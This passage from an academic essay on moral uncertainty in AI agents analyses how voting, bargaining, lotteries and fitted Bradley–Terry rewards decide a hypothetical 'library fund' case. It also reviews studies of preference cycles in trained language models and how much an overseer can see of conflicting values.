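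Using the lottery over favourites as the disagreement point protects the agent against D but not against X. Only the promises component wants X, and it prefers X only slightly to C. But if bargaining fails, X has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. X would be terrible for welfare and rights, so those components make concessions to avoid it, and the library's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.62. This amounts to a threat, although no component has made one. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, and Rethink Priorities asks how one could formally prohibit extortion between worldviews. A rule about the delegates' conduct would not help, because the threat comes from the disagreement point.

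Maximal lotteries ignore D, X, and near-copies of an option, such as the wasteful version of A. Their weakness, shared by any rule that uses only rankings, is that they cannot distinguish a good compromise from a middling option. In the last column, all three components score E at 7, but E gets only half the probability because two of them rank C higher.

All the methods respond to E, as they should. A designer who uses bargaining should have the agent search for options like E before it counts anything, because the agent can't choose a compromise that isn't among the listed options.

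### Whether one agent should draw lots

Under a weighted sum, a lottery cannot score higher than its best possible result, because its score is an average of its results' scores. The case for drawing lots therefore has to rest on fairness or the value of compromise. Fairness between theories is a weak reason, because nobody can wrong a theory. Compromise is a better reason, but a lottery is a compromise only before the draw. Once the agent has drawn A, the stranger has lost the money, just as if nobody had considered rights.

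Kaczmarek and colleagues describe an agent with 10 per cent credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 per cent credence that pushing him would violate his rights. Bargaining leaves a 10 per cent chance that the agent pushes him. One co-author finds that result plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. As an alternative, they suggest taking the most probable option whenever the bargain leaves something to chance. This rule is close to Newberry and Ord's device. It saves the man, but it makes theft certain in the library fund case.

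Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a possible defence of randomizing. If many people face the same choice and each draws lots, the population as a whole splits its resources. They set this aside because it uses an answer to moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. But a single machine may produce the same split if it makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. For donations, this is harmless and perhaps desirable. In the library fund case, about four hundred out of a thousand strangers lose their money.

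Separate draws also leave the agent open to exploitation. In the simple money pump, an agent that drew a new ballot at each offer would accept the three trades with probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.65. About 29 per cent of the time, it would accept all three and end up back with A, having paid three fees. This could not happen if it drew one component at the start and followed it throughout, because each component refuses at least one of the trades. An agent that draws lots should therefore draw once for each connected series of decisions and keep to the result.

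The agent can bargain without drawing lots. It can adopt a compromise such as E when one improves on the disagreement point for every component, and pass the decision to a person when none does.

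## Checking whether training a single objective avoids the problem

Voting, normalization and bargaining all start from components that stay separate. A designer could instead train the agent on a single reward that assigns each option a number, and have it choose the option with the highest number. Numbers always form a ranking, so this agent seems to avoid both the cycles and the need for a voting rule. This reasoning is the basis for the objection to inner voting that an agent with a single value component has none of the problems.

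The claim is plausible if the reward expresses a single value. But developers usually fit a reward to comparisons from people who hold different values, which requires some way of resolving their disagreements.

### Fitting one reward to the library fund case

Suppose a developer wants to train one reward for options A, B and C. For each training example, the developer picks two of the options, draws a component at random with probability equal to its credence, and records which option that component ranks higher. A then beats B in 65 per cent of their comparisons, B beats C in 75 per cent and C beats A in 60 per cent.

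The standard way to turn such records into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option x a score r(x) and predicts that x beats y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, include a proof that this procedure ranks options by their Borda scores. The proof has two steps:

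1. If an option won more often than the model predicts, raising its score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins therefore equal its recorded wins.
2. An option's predicted wins increase with its score, so an option with more recorded wins has a higher score.

If the developer samples every pair equally often, the library fund case gives these scores, with C set to zero:

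| | Win rates added up | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.85 | 0 |

The scores rank the options B, A, C, as the Borda count does, so the agent spends the library fund on medicine. No component ranks them this way. The ranking also reverses two of the three majorities, because the model predicts that A beats B only 48 per cent of the time and that C beats A only 43 per cent. If those had been the recorded rates, with B beating C 58 per cent of the time, there would have been no cycle but the scores would have been the same, so no one can tell from the scores alone whether there was a cycle.

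Even when the components' rankings stay the same, the order also depends on how often the developer samples each pair. If the developer samples A–B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, A scores 0.57, B 0.05 and C 0, and the agent steals. A comes first once A–B is sampled about 1.17 times as often as each of the others. If B–C is sampled less than a third as often as each of the others, C comes first and the agent builds the library.

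With equal sampling C comes last, although it has the highest credence-weighted total when a point means the same on every scale. The comparisons record that the promises component ranks C above B, but not that the gap is 10 points. C can still lose when larger gaps make a component's choices more consistent. Suppose each component chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using its own scores, so that the rights component picks B over C only 73 per cent of the time. The win rates add up to 1.04 for A, 0.99 for C and 0.97 for B, and the fitted reward favours theft. Halpern and colleagues explain that average choice frequencies cannot reliably identify the option with the highest average score, because the formula distorts the sizes of the gaps. A designer who already has the components' scores can train on their weighted sum instead, but then has to supply the exchange rates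 between their scales.

Before fitting, many developers replace all the comparisons of a pair with a single majority label. The fit then follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many pairwise votes each option wins. A, B and C win one each, so they all get the same score, and the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer building a library to stealing.

Small differences in reward can make some responses much more likely than others. In an idealised version of the usual training method, the agent's probability of giving a response is proportional to the response's probability before training times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 50, the gap of 0.07 between their rewards makes B about 29 times as likely as A.

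### What a single reward cannot represent

A better method of fitting the reward would not recover the cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no votes are tied, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. A reward that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so it cannot match a cycle. If the majorities contain no ties or cycles, they arrange the options in a single order, and the developer can assign rewards that follow it. The result covers every reward, not just Bradley–Terry rewards.

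*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures how badly even the best-fitting reward fits. If option x beats option y with probability p, then under the Bradley–Terry model log(p / (1 − p)) equals x's score minus y's. These differences must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. In the library fund case, the log-odds add up to 0.619 + 1.099 + 0.405 = 2.123, so no set of scores can match them exactly, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

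Whether a cycle appears depends on which options the reward model can distinguish. If its internal features recorded only whether the money buys medicine, it would treat A and B as the same option. Medicine would then beat the library in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and a single reward would fit that perfectly, but only because the features omit the difference between theft and a broken promise. Dong and colleagues show that richer features reduce the error from treating different options as the same, but expose more cycles. In their experiments, which included preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

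Some models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score and calculates a preference from each pair of lists. Such a model could learn all three majorities in the library fund case, but the agent would still need a way to choose. One training method, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for the mixture of responses with the best worst-case win rate against any other mixture. For a fixed list of options, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, this mixture is the maximal lottery, which is the result of a voting rule. The agent would therefore still be choosing by a vote, and it would steal with probability 0.50.

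### Which voting conditions fitted rewards violate

All of these papers are about combining people's judgements, not components inside one agent. The results on fitting and representation apply directly to components, because they depend only on how often each option beats each other option. Liu and colleagues' finding that cycles are almost certain with many responses applies less well, because it depends on people forming their rankings independently.

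Like the Borda count, fitted rewards can rank options differently when near-copies are added. If the developer adds the wasteful version of A to the comparisons and samples all pairs equally, A comes first. This is a practical problem for language models because they can express one answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

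A fitted reward can even violate the Pareto condition. Suppose the reward must equal a response's length times a single number, positive or negative, that training chooses. There are three responses, of 10, 11 and 20 words, and every component ranks the 11-word response first, the 10-word one second and the 20-word one last. Two of the three comparisons favour the shorter response, and the lengths in those two differ by 9 and 10 words, against 1 word in the third, so training chooses a negative number. The reward therefore ranks the 10-word response above the 11-word one, although every component prefers the 11-word one.

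No reward of this form could get all three comparisons right. But Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that training can also violate a unanimous preference when a reward of the permitted form could have respected it. They studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible formulas. Halpern and colleagues say that perfect unanimity is unlikely among annotators. It is more common among a few components, since three that rank options at random would all agree on one pair in four on average.

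Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce unanimous and majority preferences by adding a separate correction to each response's score. These corrections don't help with new responses, so the paper also develops a method designed to make the uncorrected reward as accurate as possible. On a set of real preferences, the resulting reward had 16 per cent fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit. If the majorities form a cycle, the developer has to discard at least one of them. In the library fund case, discarding the weakest majority, C over A, would rank theft first.

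### Where the moral choice goes

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs considerations such as duties and consequences, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements. They argue that social aggregation, which some developers hope will let them avoid moral theory, "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to places where they are hard to see. Somebody still has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and which procedure to use.

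They show how much the procedure matters with the example of a content moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a news article. Public access and historical importance favour leaving it up, and the child's nudity counts against it. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. If an option needs at least two favourable considerations to be permissible, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If any unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

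The library fund case supports their argument because whether the agent steals depends on the developer's decision to sample every pair equally often, which looks like a technical detail. Their argument does not show that combining judgements during training is worse than combining them when the agent acts. They want systems whose decisions people can challenge, correct and trace to explicit reasons, and they do not reject social aggregation.

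### Preference cycles in trained language models

A language model trained on a single reward can still make cyclic choices. Its reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, and "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three different prompts, so the scores for answers to one don't constrain the scores for answers to the others. A flexible enough reward model could therefore match all three majorities in the library fund case, and an agent trained on it would accept every trade in the simple money pump. The guarantee against cycles holds only if the agent scores the outcomes themselves, the same way whatever the question.

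In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They combined answers across wordings and both orders of presentation, then looked for cycles in random sets of three outcomes. Cycles were much rarer in larger models, and the largest had them in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets.

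Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models tended to choose the option in a particular position, which can itself produce cycles. Leaving out the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. In a second experiment with occupational tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

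Moral choices look less orderly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each violating one of seven moral principles such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. Each model made 21 comparisons at each of six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving 60 sets in total. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer rather than sampling answers. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the more probable answer in every comparison, but in only 8 did all of those answers have a probability of at least 0.9. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets each fitting a single ranking.

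These findings conflict less than they seem to. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples, and a single cyclic triple makes it impossible to rank the whole set. Even if only 1 per cent of triples were cyclic, up to 35 per cent of the sets could fail to fit a ranking, and 40 per cent actually failed. If coin tosses had decided every comparison, only about one set in 416 would have fitted a ranking.

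A bigger concern is that reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from the question format rather than a conflict of values. Wasson and colleagues also ran every model without letting it reason first, and reasoning might have made the choices more consistent.

Averaging the 12 sets for each model made four of the five models look transitive. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Averaging can therefore hide cycles, so it is better to check for them first. Tests that compare only pairs can miss other kinds of inconsistency. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes in graded steps and found a clear overall trend in most models' evaluations, but the evaluations moved strictly in the expected order only 59.5 per cent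 of the time on average.

One explanation for the cycles is that a trained model still contains several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, including dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the wording and order of the questions were fixed, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain them.

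A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", though they make no claim about the mechanism inside the model. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But for several models, more than one ranking was also needed to predict answers about the populations of American cities, a factual matter that involves no values. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings exactly. A mixture can predict better without being an accurate description, so its better predictions are weak evidence that trained models contain anything like separate moral components.

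### Comparing the two designs

An agent that ranks outcomes by one fixed score cannot prefer outcomes in a cycle, so the simple money pump does not work on it. It also has no separate components that could learn to vote strategically.

The disadvantage is that an overseer learns little from the single score. In the library fund case, an overseer who sees only the fitted rewards of 0.34, 0.27 and 0 can't tell that anything is wrong. The separate scores show that each option gets 0 from one component, which is a good reason to look for a compromise or ask somebody before acting.

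Separate components are also easier to correct. Under the Borda count, a small drop in the credence in rights would make the agent steal. An overseer considering that change could discover this before the agent acted by recalculating three totals. With a fitted reward, the overseer would have to collect new comparisons or reweight the existing ones, then train again.

Some compromises can stay hidden even when components are kept separate. A component that is a learned reward model already contains a compromise between the people who supplied its training data, and Baum and Slavkovik's argument applies to that compromise too. Making the weights easy for an overseer to change also makes them easy for an intruder to change.

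A designer can add the components' scores using fixed weights, let the agent act on the total, and show the overseer the separate scores. The agent then ranks outcomes without cycles, and the overseer can still see where the components conflict. This requires weights that somebody can defend, which may not exist if the objectives are incommensurable. A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can still record which value each comparison reflects and how often each pair appears, and check the majority preferences for cycles before fitting a reward to the comparisons.
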